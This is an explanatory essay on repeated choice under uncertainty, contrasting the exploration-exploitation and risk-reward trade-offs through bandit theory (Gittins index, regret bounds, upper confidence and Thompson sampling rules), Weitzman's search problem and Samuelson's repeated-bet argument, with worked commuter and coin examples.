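# Exploration against exploitation and risk against reward in repeated choice: when each decides, and how they interact

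## The two trade-offs and how they differ

Anyone who chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs faces two trade-offs. The first is between exploration and exploitation, which means either trying an option to learn about its payoffs or taking the one that looks best on current knowledge. The second is between risk and reward, which means accepting either a lower average payoff or a wider spread of payoffs. The first trade-off arises only while the odds are in doubt, but the second remains even when the chooser knows them exactly.

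Suppose a commuter allows an hour for the journey to work and counts the minutes left over on arrival as the day's payoff. After years of travel, the commuter knows that the familiar route leaves 22 minutes on half of all mornings and 18 on the other half. The commuter has never taken the second route and doesn't know its odds, until a colleague who has used it for years explains that it leaves 30 minutes on half of all mornings and 14 on the rest. The commuter now knows the odds of both routes but still has to choose between them. The second route averages 22 minutes against 20, but a bad morning leaves 14 instead of 18. How much spread to accept for two extra minutes on average is a matter of preference, so further journeys can't settle it.

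Real commuters rarely have such a colleague. In February 2014 a 48-hour strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, followed 18,113 regular travellers through the strike, then looked at those who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before it. A week after the stations reopened, people who had deviated from their usual journey during the strike were about 5 percentage points more likely to have changed route than those who had not, although the better routes had been available before the strike.

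### Arms, rounds and regret

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms after the lever of a slot machine, in which the chooser sees only the payoff of the chosen arm. A commuter who takes the familiar route, for example, learns that it took 22 or 18 minutes that morning but learns nothing about the other route. The horizon is the number of rounds that count. A two-minute difference in average travel time adds up to 10 minutes over five mornings and 500 minutes over 250.

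Many models have no fixed last round and instead discount future payoffs, multiplying the payoff of round *t* by γ^(t−1) for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 20 minutes in round 11 counts as about 7 minutes. The weights of an endless series add up to 10, so the whole series matters to the chooser about as much as ten undiscounted rounds would.

Regret is the shortfall against the best strategy available to someone who knew the odds. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) uses the usual benchmark, which is the total expected payoff from always playing the arm with the highest mean. By that measure, a commuter who stays on the familiar route for 250 mornings has a regret of 500 minutes. A commuter who cares about how much travel times vary needs a different benchmark, and the same choices may then have zero regret.

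### Spread, for someone who knows the odds

Risk here means the spread of an arm's payoffs when the odds are known. The familiar route has a standard deviation of 2 minutes (a variance of 4), and the second route has a standard deviation of 8 minutes (a variance of 64). Methods for weighing spread against the average don't always agree.

Expected utility theory assigns a utility to every payoff and averages the utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average, corresponds to a concave utility function, one whose slope falls as the payoff grows. If a meeting is about to start, each minute above 18 might add one unit of utility, while each minute below 18 might subtract three. With the utility of 18 minutes set at 18, the familiar route scores 20 and the second route scores (30 + 6)/2 = 18. This commuter therefore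 values the second route the same as a sure 18 minutes, although it averages 22. Risk aversion alone doesn't determine which route is better, though. With utility equal to the square root of the minutes, which is also concave, the second route scores higher, at 4.61 against 4.47.

The mean-variance criterion is cruder and easier to compute. It scores an arm by μ − aσ², the mean minus a penalty *a* for each unit of variance. At a = 0.05 the familiar route scores 19.8 and the second route 18.8, but the order reverses once *a* falls below 1/30. Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, write the same criterion as γμ − σ², where γ is now a tolerance for risk, not a discount factor. When γ is very large, only the mean matters, and when γ = 0, only the variance does. They give the example of a traveller on the way to an important meeting, who may sensibly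 pick a route that is slightly slower on average but has a small variance.

Variance treats a pleasant surprise as badly as a nasty one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) ignores the pleasant ones and takes the average payoff over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. Imagine a third route that leaves 25 minutes on nine mornings in ten and none on the tenth. It beats the second route on both counts that the mean-variance criterion uses, with a mean of 22.5 and a variance of 56.25. Yet its worst tenth of mornings averages 0 minutes, against 14 for the second route. (Tan and colleagues define CVaR for losses, where high numbers are bad, so in their formulas it is the average of the largest values.)

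### Doubt about the odds

Without the colleague, the commuter has to learn the second route's average by travelling it, and the remaining doubt about that average is estimation uncertainty. After *n* mornings on a route with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, the standard error of the observed average is 8/√n minutes, which is 8 minutes after one morning, 4 after four and 1 after sixty-four. The standard deviation of a single morning's travel time stays at 8 minutes throughout. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011) make the same distinction in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, where risk is the uncertainty that would remain after even the best learning.

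The two are separate but connected. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025) point out in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* that estimation uncertainty comes from risk, since a pastry that tasted the same every time would need only one tasting. A newcomer would need four mornings on the familiar route, where the standard deviation is 2 minutes, to estimate the average with a standard error of one minute, and sixty-four mornings on the second route.

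Suppose a chooser can toss either of two coins, each of which pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails. The first coin is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, and the chooser thinks these equally likely. With only one toss, the coins are equally good, since each pays 1 with probability one half. With two tosses, it is better to start with the second coin. The first toss pays 0.5 on average and shows which kind of coin it is. The chooser can then keep a two-headed coin, which pays 1, or replace a two-tailed one with the fair coin, which pays 0.5 on average. The second toss therefore pays 0.75 on average, for a total of 1.25, compared with 1 for tossing the fair coin twice. The extra 0.25 is the value of information, and it exists only because the chooser can use the result of the first toss when choosing the second.

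Two rounds are enough here because one toss reveals everything. Noisy arms take longer to learn about, and a horizon can be too short for learning to be worthwhile. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states that if the means of two arms differ by Δ, a horizon much shorter than 1/Δ² leaves no time to identify the better one. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, 1/Δ² is 100 rounds.

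Economists call it ambiguity when the odds are unknown, and their standard example allows no learning. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, and people choose an urn to draw from, winning a prize if the ball is red. Most choose the first urn. When black wins the prize instead, most still choose the first urn. They act as if red and black each had a chance below 50 per cent in the second urn, which no single set of probabilities allows. Daniel Ellsberg described this paradox in 1961, and the attitude behind it is called ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds beyond the dislike of risk. It conflicts with Leonard Savage's theory of subjective expected utility, in which people who don't know the odds assign their own and treat them as if they were known.

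*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found that ambiguity aversion was mild on average but varied widely between people. It analysed the choices of 154 people who divided a series of budgets among three assets, each of which paid off in one of three states. The participants knew that one state had a probability of one third, and that the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. Their choices fitted expected utility about as well as choices in a matching experiment where people knew all three probabilities. A model that included an attitude to ambiguity fitted 42.9 per cent of the participants better, while a model with one fixed set of probabilities fitted 44.8 per cent better.

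### Four situations

Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | Indifferent to risk | Averse to risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Odds known** | Nothing: play the arm with the highest mean every time | How much average payoff to give up for less spread, and whether to switch arms over the rounds |
| **Odds unknown** | How many rounds to spend finding the arm with the highest mean | How much to spend on learning, which now covers spreads as well as means, when the trials themselves add to the spread |

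In the top left cell, the commuter takes the second route every day and has no use for experience. Experience can matter in the top right cell. *Approximate Optimality and the Risk/Reward Tradeoff in a Class of Bandit Problems* (Chen, Epstein and Zhang, 2024) studies that cell, with a decision-maker who knows every distribution from the start. This person learns nothing about the next payoff from past ones, but past payoffs may change the person's willingness to gamble again. For example, a gambler who is ahead may play differently from one who is behind.

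Most work on bandit problems belongs in the bottom left cell because, as Chen and colleagues observe, it assumes a chooser who cares only about expected total payoff. They consider both trade-offs and their interaction important, but study only the risk/reward trade-off as a first step because it had received so little theoretical analysis. Most everyday decisions fall in the bottom right cell, which is the hardest to analyse. Ambiguity aversion can affect choices anywhere in the bottom row, including those of someone who is indifferent to risk.

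### Why people confuse them

An untried option is often a variable one too, so a person may avoid it for at least three reasons. A commuter who won't try the second route may dislike how much its travel time varies, or may dislike not knowing its odds. The commuter may also have neither dislike but expect to learn too little to justify the trouble, perhaps because of a move to another city next month.

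The third explanation can produce the same choices as the first. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) considers a chooser who maximizes expected discounted payoff and so is not averse to risk. For such a chooser, an arm is worth its estimated mean plus an exploration bonus, the value of what a trial may reveal. An earlier result by Yao, which Piray extends, shows that when payoffs are normally distributed with an unknown mean, greater uncertainty about the mean never lowers the bonus. Greater noise in the payoffs never raises it, because the chooser learns less from each noisy trial. Of two equally unfamiliar arms with the same estimated mean, this chooser has no reason to prefer the noisier one and often has reason to avoid it, which an observer could easily mistake for a dislike of spread.

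The two coins separate the explanations more cleanly. For the first toss, they offer the same gamble. Over two tosses, starting with the unknown coin raises the chance of winning twice from one quarter to one half and leaves the chance of winning nothing at one quarter, so it is the better plan however risk-averse the chooser is. If someone accepts the stated beliefs and still starts with the fair coin, the explanation must be something other than risk aversion, such as ambiguity aversion or a failure to think one toss ahead.

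The vocabulary adds to the confusion. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, an influential statement of the first trade-off, lists "risk taking" and "variation" among the things that exploration includes. In psychology, participants are not told the odds in several standard measures of "risk-taking". In one, people pump up a balloon that may burst at any moment, without being told how likely that is. De Groot and Thurik (2018), in *Disentangling Risk and Uncertainty*, reviewed the articles that used this task or a common questionnaire on risky activities, and judged that 88.3 per cent did not distinguish known from unknown odds. The figure was 78.3 per cent when they gave every debatable case the benefit of the doubt. Any of the three explanations could account for a cautious score on the balloon task.

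Other meanings of the word "risk" add to this confusion. In everyday and clinical speech, it usually means the chance of something bad, as in a one-in-ten risk of missing the meeting. In statistics, the risk of a decision rule is its expected loss. A rule that loses exactly 5 every time therefore has a risk of 5, but it has no risk if the word means spread.

The London commuters show how hard it is to distinguish the explanations by behaviour alone. Larcom and colleagues calculate that if these travellers had been searching rationally, trying the best untried route for a single day must have cost them more than £380. They find that implausible and suggest that people were too pessimistic about the alternatives. But their calculation compares the cost of a trial with the average time saved, valued over four years at a discount rate of 4 per cent, and doesn't account for dislike of variable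 journey times or unknown odds. One traveller in their data went from Richmond to St James's every morning until the strike closed both stations, then switched to a route from North Sheen to Waterloo and kept to it for the rest of the period. The new route was both shorter and less variable, so dislike of variability is a poor explanation for this traveller's earlier choice.

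## The theory of exploration when risk does not matter

A chooser who cares only about the expected total payoff can ignore variances, but choosing well is still hard when the odds are unknown. An arm may look best only because the chooser has hardly tried the others. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1930s, at first for choosing between medical treatments.

### Two rounds with an unknown arm

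Suppose a known arm pays 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise nothing. A second arm also pays 1 or nothing, but the chooser doesn't know its success probability θ and considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). The second arm's expected payoff is 0.50, so with one round left, the known arm is better, at 0.55.

With two rounds left, playing the known arm twice yields 1.10 on average. The value of trying the unknown arm first depends on how one result would change the estimate of θ. For a uniform prior, Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* gives the estimate after *s* successes and *f* failures as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). One success therefore raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3.

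1. Round one pays 0.50 on average.
2. Half the time it brings a success. The unknown arm now promises 0.667 against 0.55, so the chooser stays with it.
3. Half the time it brings a failure. The unknown arm now promises only 0.333, so the chooser moves to the known arm and expects 0.55.
4. Round two therefore pays 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.608 on average, for a total of 1.108.

The trial lowers the expected reward by 0.05 in round one and raises it by 0.058 in round two. The gain of 0.058 is the value of information. Delaying the trial until round two yields an expected total of only 1.05, because no round is left in which to use the result.

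The margin is small over two rounds but grows quickly as rounds are added. With three rounds, the chooser plays the unknown arm again after a first success, and expects 1.35 from the last two rounds. After a first failure, the chooser returns to the known arm and expects 1.10. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.725, against 1.65 for the known arm throughout. The known arm is the better first choice only if its success probability is above 0.500 with one round left, 0.556 with two and 0.591 with three. Discounting makes exploration less attractive. If the chooser multiplies round-two payoffs by γ, the gain of 0.058 shrinks to 0.058γ, which exceeds the first-round loss only if γ is above 6/7, or about 0.857.

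### The Gittins index

The same break-even question solves the problem for any number of independent arms, provided that the rounds never end and the chooser discounts future payoffs at a constant rate. John Gittins and a co-author, Jones, presented this result in 1972, and Gittins published a further account in 1979. It assigns each arm a number, now called the Gittins index:

G = max over τ of E(X₁ + γX₂ + … + γ^(τ−1)X_τ) / E(1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1))

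Here X₁, X₂ and so on are the payoffs from successive plays of the arm, and τ is the play after which the chooser stops. The decision to stop may depend on the results so far. The numerator is the expected discounted payoff up to that point, and the denominator is the expected discounted number of rounds. The index is the best average payoff per round that a chooser can get from the arm while free to quit at any time. Weber describes it as a fair charge, the most a gambler would pay per round for the right to play the arm at least once and then stop at will. The theorem is that always playing the arm with the highest index maximizes the expected total discounted payoff.

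For the unknown arm in the example, with γ = 0.9, one simple plan is to quit at the first failure. With a uniform prior, the first *k* plays all succeed with probability 1/(k + 1). The numerator is then 1/2 + 0.9/3 + 0.81/4 + …, or 1.73, and the denominator is 1 + 0.9/2 + 0.81/3 + …, or 2.56, which gives a ratio of 0.677. Plans that tolerate some failures do better, and the best achieves 0.7029 in the table that Weber reproduces. A chooser with this discount factor should therefore start with the unknown arm, whose estimated mean is 0.50, even if the known arm yields 0.70. The discount factor makes a large difference: quitting at the first failure gives 0.557 at γ = 0.5 and 0.793 at γ = 0.99.

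Weber's table also shows a less promising arm winning. A drug with one success in three trials has an estimated success rate of 0.40 and an index of 0.5163. A drug with five successes in eleven trials has a higher estimate, 0.46, but an index of 0.5156, so the next patient should get the first drug. (Weber's slide prints the estimates as 3/7 and 7/15, which belong to drugs with one more success and one more failure each.)

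The theorem was such an advance because it removed so much calculation. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, point out that *n* arms with *m* possible states each have mⁿ joint states. Ten arms with 100 states each therefore have 10²⁰ joint states, but the index requires solving only ten separate problems of 100 states. The problem can be separated this way because the chooser plays one arm at a time, the other arms don't change, and each payoff depends only on the arm played. The separation also relies on adding up expected payoffs, so index rules for risk-averse choosers need a separate argument.

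Even a patient chooser should give up only a limited amount for the sake of learning. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2018), in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, measure the sacrifice in each round as the gap between the highest expected payoff on present knowledge and the expected payoff of the arm actually played. Under an optimal rule, the expected sum of these gaps over all rounds is at most

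(B − W) × γ/(1 − γ)

where B and W are the expected payoffs per round of someone who knew the odds and always played the best or the worst arm. The reasoning is short. The chooser can always ignore further results and stay with the arm that looks best, so a sacrifice now makes sense only if it raises the expected payoff later, and that can never rise past B. In the example B − W is 0.2525, so the limit is about 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99.

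As a result, if the arms' means all differ, an optimal chooser plays every arm but one only a finite number of times, so it may settle permanently on the wrong arm. After a few early failures on the unknown arm, it is optimal to switch to the known one. Playing the known arm gives no information about the unknown arm, so the chooser never switches back, even if θ is 0.9.

### Regret when every round counts equally

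Discounting fits some problems badly, since the last patient in a trial matters as much as the first. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered two coins of unknown bias and a fixed number of tosses, each paying a dollar for heads. One simple rule is to keep a coin after heads and switch after tails. If the coins land heads with probabilities *a* and *b*, this earns a long-run average per toss of

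(a + b − 2ab)/(2 − a − b)

Robbins compared the switching rule with always tossing the better coin and called the difference in average winnings the loss "due to ignorance". This loss is at most 17.2 cents a toss, whereas picking a coin at random and keeping it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss. But the switching rule's loss continues however long the tossing goes on, because the rule uses only the latest toss.

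Robbins then gave a rule whose average loss per toss falls to zero. The chooser reserves a sparse set of rounds for each coin and otherwise plays the coin with the higher average so far. For instance, the first coin could get rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the second rounds 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. These reserved rounds make up about 2 per cent of the first 10,000, but they never stop, so the chooser can eventually correct a wrong impression caused by early bad luck.

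A loss per toss that falls to zero still leaves open how fast total regret must grow. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins answered that in 1985. Over a long horizon of T rounds, the expected number of plays of an inferior arm is at least about

ln T / K

Each of those plays adds the gap Δ between the arm's mean and the best mean to the regret, so total regret is at least about the sum of Δ ln T / K over the inferior arms. K measures how fast an arm's rewards provide evidence that it is worse than the best arm. For arms whose reward is 1 or 0, with success probability *p* for the inferior arm and *p\** for the best, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence p ln(p/p\*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p\*)). The bound applies to every rule whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the arms' reward probabilities. This excludes a rule that always plays the first arm, which has no regret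 when that arm is the best.

The logarithm arises because wrongly abandoning the best arm loses reward in proportion to T, so the chance of doing so has to shrink roughly as 1/T. Each further trial cuts that chance by a constant factor, so the number of trials has to grow with ln T. For success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, K is 0.0204. In the long run, each tenfold increase in the horizon then requires about 113 more plays of the worse arm and adds about 11 to regret. By contrast, someone who picks an arm at random and keeps it has ten times the regret after ten times as many rounds. These figures are averages, and a single run can lose far more.

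Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published a simple rule in 2002 whose regret also grows only logarithmically. It is for payoffs between 0 and 1. After trying each arm once, the chooser plays the arm with the highest value of

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

where x̄ is the arm's average payoff so far, *n* is the number of times the chooser has played it and *t* is the current round. The sum is an upper confidence bound, a value that the arm's true mean is unlikely to exceed. At round 100, an arm with an average of 0.6 over 80 plays scores 0.94, while one with an average of 0.5 over 20 plays scores 1.18 and gets the next play.

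The oldest rule, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses chance instead of a bonus:

P(play arm i) = P(arm i has the highest mean, given the results so far)

To follow this rule, the chooser draws one random value for each arm from the current beliefs about its mean, then plays the arm with the highest draw. In the two-arm example, θ exceeds 0.55 with probability 0.45, so the chooser starts with the unknown arm 45 per cent of the time, whether there is one round left or a thousand. Over two rounds, the average total reward is 1.074, which is less than the chooser would get by never exploring.

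Over long horizons Thompson sampling does much better. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling* that the method meets the Lai-Robbins bound when every payoff is 1 or 0, settling a question they describe as open since 1933.

### Why doubt attracts and noise does not

None of these rules penalises spread, and some favour the arm whose mean is more uncertain. Greater uncertainty about the mean raises the expected total because the chooser can drop the arm if it turns out badly. In the following three cases, the first play of the unknown arm is an even gamble and only the beliefs about θ differ. Starting with this arm gives an expected total over two rounds of 1.05 if the chooser is certain that θ is 0.5, 1.108 with the uniform prior, and 1.275 if θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as with the coin that has two heads or two tails.

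Noise in individual payoffs does not make an arm more attractive in this way, as Yao's result for normal payoffs showed. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that the optimal rule stays the same if the chooser receives each arm's mean as the payoff and sees the random result only as information. So it makes no difference whether the known arm pays 1 with probability 0.55 or pays 0.55 every time. Noise on the unknown arm does harm because each trial reveals less about θ. If that arm paid exactly θ each time, one trial would reveal θ, and the chooser could then get the larger of θ and 0.55 in round two. That averages 0.651, which would raise the expected two-round total from 1.108 to 1.151.

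The Lai-Robbins bound quantifies the effect of this blurring. For normally distributed payoffs with a known standard deviation σ, K equals Δ²/(2σ²), so the required number of trials is about 2σ² ln T / Δ². Doubling the standard deviation quadruples that number. Some upper confidence rules give noisier arms a larger bonus only because more doubt remains about their means after the same number of trials, although the bonus can look like a preference for noise.

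Economists met the same attraction in a problem about search. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studied a searcher who faces several sources of reward, usually pictured as closed boxes. Each box holds a prize from its own known distribution, opening it costs a fee, and the searcher finally keeps only the best prize found. A box's reservation price is the prize *z* that would leave a searcher who already had it indifferent between stopping and opening the box. Without discounting, the definition in *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015) reduces to

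c = E(max(x − z, 0))

where *c* is the fee and *x* the unknown prize. The optimal policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best prize in hand exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

Suppose box A costs 10 to open and is equally likely to hold 50 or 90. Box B costs 15 and holds 200 with probability one quarter and otherwise nothing. Box A has the higher average (70 against 50), the lower fee and much less spread. But its reservation price, which solves 10 = ½(90 − z), is 70, while box B's, which solves 15 = ¼(200 − z), is 140, so the searcher should open B first. Opening B first yields 80 on average after fees, against 77.5 for opening A first. The difference arises because finding 200 in B ends the search and saves A's fee, whereas a searcher who starts with A will want to open B whatever A contains. According to *Recent Developments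 in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), Weitzman's own example has the same structure. The box that looks worse on mean, fee, minimum and variance comes first, because the searcher learns more from opening it about what to do next.

This searcher has no liking for risk. If the rules allowed only one box, A would be worth 60 and B only 35, and the searcher would take A. If B's prizes changed but still averaged 50, B alone would still be worth exactly 35 after the fee, but its reservation price could be very different. A certain prize of 50 gives a reservation price of 35, and a one-in-eight chance of 400 gives 280. The wider spread adds value only because the searcher can discard a bad prize and look elsewhere, so the added value is an option value. Payoff noise gives the searcher no such option, because it is drawn afresh on every play.

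### Optimal rules from differential equations

The Lai-Robbins bound can't tell a chooser which rule to use, because Thompson sampling and well-designed upper confidence rules both attain it. The Gittins index doesn't help either when the number of rounds is fixed, since the optimal rule then is not an index rule. Adusumilli (2025), in *Risk and Optimal Policies in Bandit Experiments*, found a way to calculate the optimum approximately and measure how far the usual rules fall short. ("Risk" in that title means expected regret.)

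The method concentrates on the hardest cases. If the gap between two arms is much larger than 1/√T, the chooser soon finds the better one, and if it is much smaller, a wrong choice costs little. Adusumilli therefore lets the gap shrink in proportion to 1/√T as the horizon grows. In the limit, an arm's accumulated payoff *x* moves like Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The chooser needs to keep track only of *x* and the share of rounds *q* spent on each arm, along with the elapsed time *t*, which runs from 0 to 1. For one unknown arm and a known arm that pays zero, the smallest achievable future regret V satisfies

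∂V/∂t + m⁺ + min{0, −m + ∂V/∂q + m ∂V/∂x + ½σ² ∂²V/∂x²} = 0, with V = 0 at t = 1

Here *m* is the current estimate of the unknown arm's mean, and m⁺ is the expected payoff of someone who knew the mean and played the arm only if it was positive. Inside the braces, the zero stands for playing the known arm and the longer expression for playing the unknown one. In the longer expression, −m is the immediate loss, and the derivatives give the effect of another observation on later regret. The chooser plays the unknown arm as long as the longer expression is negative. A computer solves the equation backwards from t = 1, much as the two-round example is solved from its last round.

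In the solution, the chooser plays the unknown arm as long as that arm's accumulated payoff stays above a threshold. The threshold starts below zero and rises as time runs out, so the chooser explores less and less. With independent arms and normal priors, the optimal rule can be written as an average plus a bonus, like an upper confidence bound.

Thompson sampling falls well short of this standard, with expected regret that is often twice the minimum. Adusumilli argues that it explores too much because it trades exploration off against exploitation even when both favour the same arm. In the two-arm example, after a first success the unknown arm has the higher estimated payoff, 0.667 against 0.55, and is also the only arm left to learn about. Thompson sampling still has a 30 per cent chance of playing the known arm next. In Adusumilli's calculations with one unknown arm, always playing that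 arm when its estimate is at least as high as the known payoff cuts regret by 15 to 20 per cent.

A well-tuned upper confidence rule comes much closer to the optimum than Thompson sampling does. Adusumilli used a rule called MOSS, whose bonus depends on the share of the horizon already spent on an arm, and tuned the size of the bonus to the problem. One test simulated 5,000 visits to a website with a known conversion rate of 5 per cent and a new version with an unknown rate. Worst-case regret was about 80 per cent above the optimum for Thompson sampling and about 110 per cent above it for textbook MOSS, but only 7 to 10 per cent above it for tuned MOSS. In a second test, modelled on the *Washington Post*'s experiments with images for news articles, tuned MOSS came within 15 per cent of the minimum regret. But the best bonus size is very sensitive to the prior, so a chooser with poor initial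 beliefs may lose some of this advantage.

These results are consistent with the proof that Thompson sampling is optimal in the long run, which holds the gap between the arms fixed as the horizon grows. In Adusumilli's analysis, the gap shrinks as the horizon grows, so the better arm never becomes easy to identify.

The method also estimates the smallest worst-case regret that any rule can guarantee, a question Robbins raised in 1952. For one unknown arm against a known one, Adusumilli puts the lower bound at 0.373σ√T. With a standard deviation σ of 0.5 and T = 10,000 rounds, that is a regret of about 19. The hardest case for the chooser is then an unknown arm that is either about 0.0125 worse than the known one or about 0.0085 better, and is somewhat more likely to be worse.

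The calculations assume that the payoff variances are known, but a real chooser would have to estimate them. The resemblance to upper confidence bounds also no longer holds when the arms' means are related. It can then be optimal to play an arm whose upper bound is lower than the others', because its payoffs give so much information about all of the arms.

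## The theory of repeated gambles when the odds are known

When the odds are known, a gambler learns nothing from another round, but the number of rounds can still change the gambler's decision. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalled offering some lunch colleagues a bet on one coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to play if Samuelson promised a hundred such bets.

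### One bet refused, a hundred accepted

The colleague was relying on the law of averages. A hundred bets win $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing money overall is less than 1 in 2,000, because the colleague would have to win 33 tosses or fewer. Samuelson objected that the worst possible loss had also grown, from $100 to $10,000, and that someone who maximizes expected utility can't look only at the chance of coming out ahead. Someone who looked only at that chance would risk a million dollars to win a million at odds of 51 to 49, and could also prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

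Samuelson then proved that if a person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth that a sequence of bets could lead to, the sequence is not worth accepting either. The proof works backwards from the last toss. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, this person would rather skip the hundredth, so a contract for 100 bets is worse than a contract for 99. By the same reasoning, a contract for 99 is worse than a contract for 98, and so on down to no bets at all.

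Suppose utility is −2^(−w/100), where *w* is wealth in dollars. A person with this exponential utility feels the same about a given bet at any level of wealth. One of Samuelson's bets multiplies expected utility, which is negative, by ½(¼ + 2) = 1.125, so it is as bad as a sure loss of $17. A hundred bets multiply it by 1.125^100 and are as bad as a sure loss of $1,699.

Samuelson thought the colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss. Its owners become safer only if there are more of them to share the risk. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. The person with exponential utility would value those bets at about $49, close to their average winnings of $50.

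The theorem's condition is demanding, though, and the colleague may not have met it. Suppose each dollar above the colleague's current wealth adds one unit of utility and each dollar below it subtracts 3.5. One bet then lowers expected utility by 75 and two bets lower it by 25, but three raise it by 56 and a hundred by about 5,000. These preferences fit what the colleague said, including the refusal of two bets, and are consistent with maximizing expected utility. After a win or two, the next bet can no longer push wealth below its starting point, so it becomes acceptable. Samuelson allows for such cases in his last footnote, where he warns that a long sequence may be worth accepting if single bets become acceptable at higher incomes.

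The example works only if the colleague keeps measuring gains and losses from their original wealth. Someone who measured from their current wealth after every toss would face the same unattractive bet each time. Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk aversion or myopia?*, found signs of this narrow view, which they call myopic loss aversion. Their subjects were sensitive to the amount they could lose on a single trial even when the distribution of the overall result stayed the same.

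A smooth utility function can produce the opposite pattern, in which a person accepts one bet but refuses several. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, studied people who mind a given bet less as they grow richer. Whelan proved that the more small bets a package contains, the more wealth a person needs to accept it, and numerical examples with larger bets gave the same result. If utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, a person needs just over $400 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, but $1,103 to accept eleven.

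### Bets the gambler can decline

Samuelson's colleague would have had to play all hundred bets. A gambler who can decline each bet as it comes is better off, and may have more reason to accept the first one. Gollier (1996) showed in *Repeated Optional Gambles and Risk Aversion* that the option to take identical bets later always increases the willingness to gamble today.

With utility −1/w, the minimum wealth for accepting the first bet is as follows:

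| Offer | Minimum wealth |
|---|---|
| One bet | about $400 |
| Two bets, both compulsory | about $435 |
| One bet now, with the option of a second | about $376 |

Suppose someone with $390 would refuse a single bet. If they accept the first of two optional bets and win, they have $590, which is enough to make the second attractive. If they lose, they have $290 and decline the second. The option of a second bet therefore makes winning the first more valuable without making losing it worse. This option is worth nothing to the person with exponential utility, who would refuse the second bet even after a win.

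Gollier also showed that future bets need not encourage gambling today if they differ from today's bet. Suppose someone with $410 is offered Samuelson's bet today and a coin toss tomorrow that wins $1,000 or loses $150. This person would accept today's bet if it were the only one, but should refuse it when tomorrow's is also available, because a loss today would leave only $310, too little to make risking $150 worthwhile.

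### A utility for long horizons

Gollier's gambler chooses between a bet and a sure thing. Chen, Epstein and Zhang, in *Approximate Optimality and the Risk/Reward Tradeoff Given Repeated Gambles*, let every option be risky and ask whether sticking with one option or switching is better over a long horizon. Their gambler knows the odds of every option, and the payoffs are independent from round to round.

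This is the September 2024 version of the paper. The January version, by Chen and colleagues, has the same theorems, but its title referred to "a Class of Bandit Problems" instead of repeated gambles. *Economic Theory* published the paper in volume 79 in 2025, according to EconPapers' *Details about Larry Epstein*.

For a horizon of *n* rounds, the chooser maximizes the expected value of a utility u(x, y), where

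x = (Z₁ + … + Zₙ)/n

y = [(Z₁ − m₁) + … + (Zₙ − mₙ)]/√n

Zᵢ is the payoff in round *i*, and mᵢ is the mean of the arm played in that round. *x* is the average payoff, and *y* measures accumulated luck, the amount by which payoffs have exceeded or fallen short of the means of the chosen arms. A payoff of 3 is good luck from an arm with a mean of 2, but neither good nor bad luck from an arm with a mean of 3.

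The different divisors keep risk relevant over a long horizon. Suppose arm 1 pays 1 or 5 with equal probability, for a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, and arm 2 pays 1 or 3 with equal probability, for a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. After 10,000 rounds of arm 1, the average payoff has a standard deviation of only 0.02, while the two means differ by 1. Someone who cared only about getting a high average payoff would therefore choose arm 1, however risk-averse they were.

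Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* examines a philosophical argument against risk aversion that uses the same reasoning. The argument is that each decision is one of a very long series, so theories that allow risk aversion recommend nearly the same choices as theories that don't. Chen and colleagues avoid this outcome by dividing accumulated luck by √n instead of *n*. The standard deviation of a sum of independent payoffs grows in proportion to √n, so for arm 1 the standard deviation of *y* is 2 whether there are 10 rounds or 10,000.

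### Means, variances and redundant arms

The paper's first theorem is that, as the horizon grows, the best achievable expected utility approaches a limit that depends only on the arms' means and variances. It requires a continuous utility function that doesn't grow too fast, and payoffs without excessively heavy tails. For example, an arm that pays 3.2 with probability 100/101 and loses 17 with probability 1/101 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, the same as arm 1. The two arms are therefore equally good in the limit, although arm 1 never loses anything.

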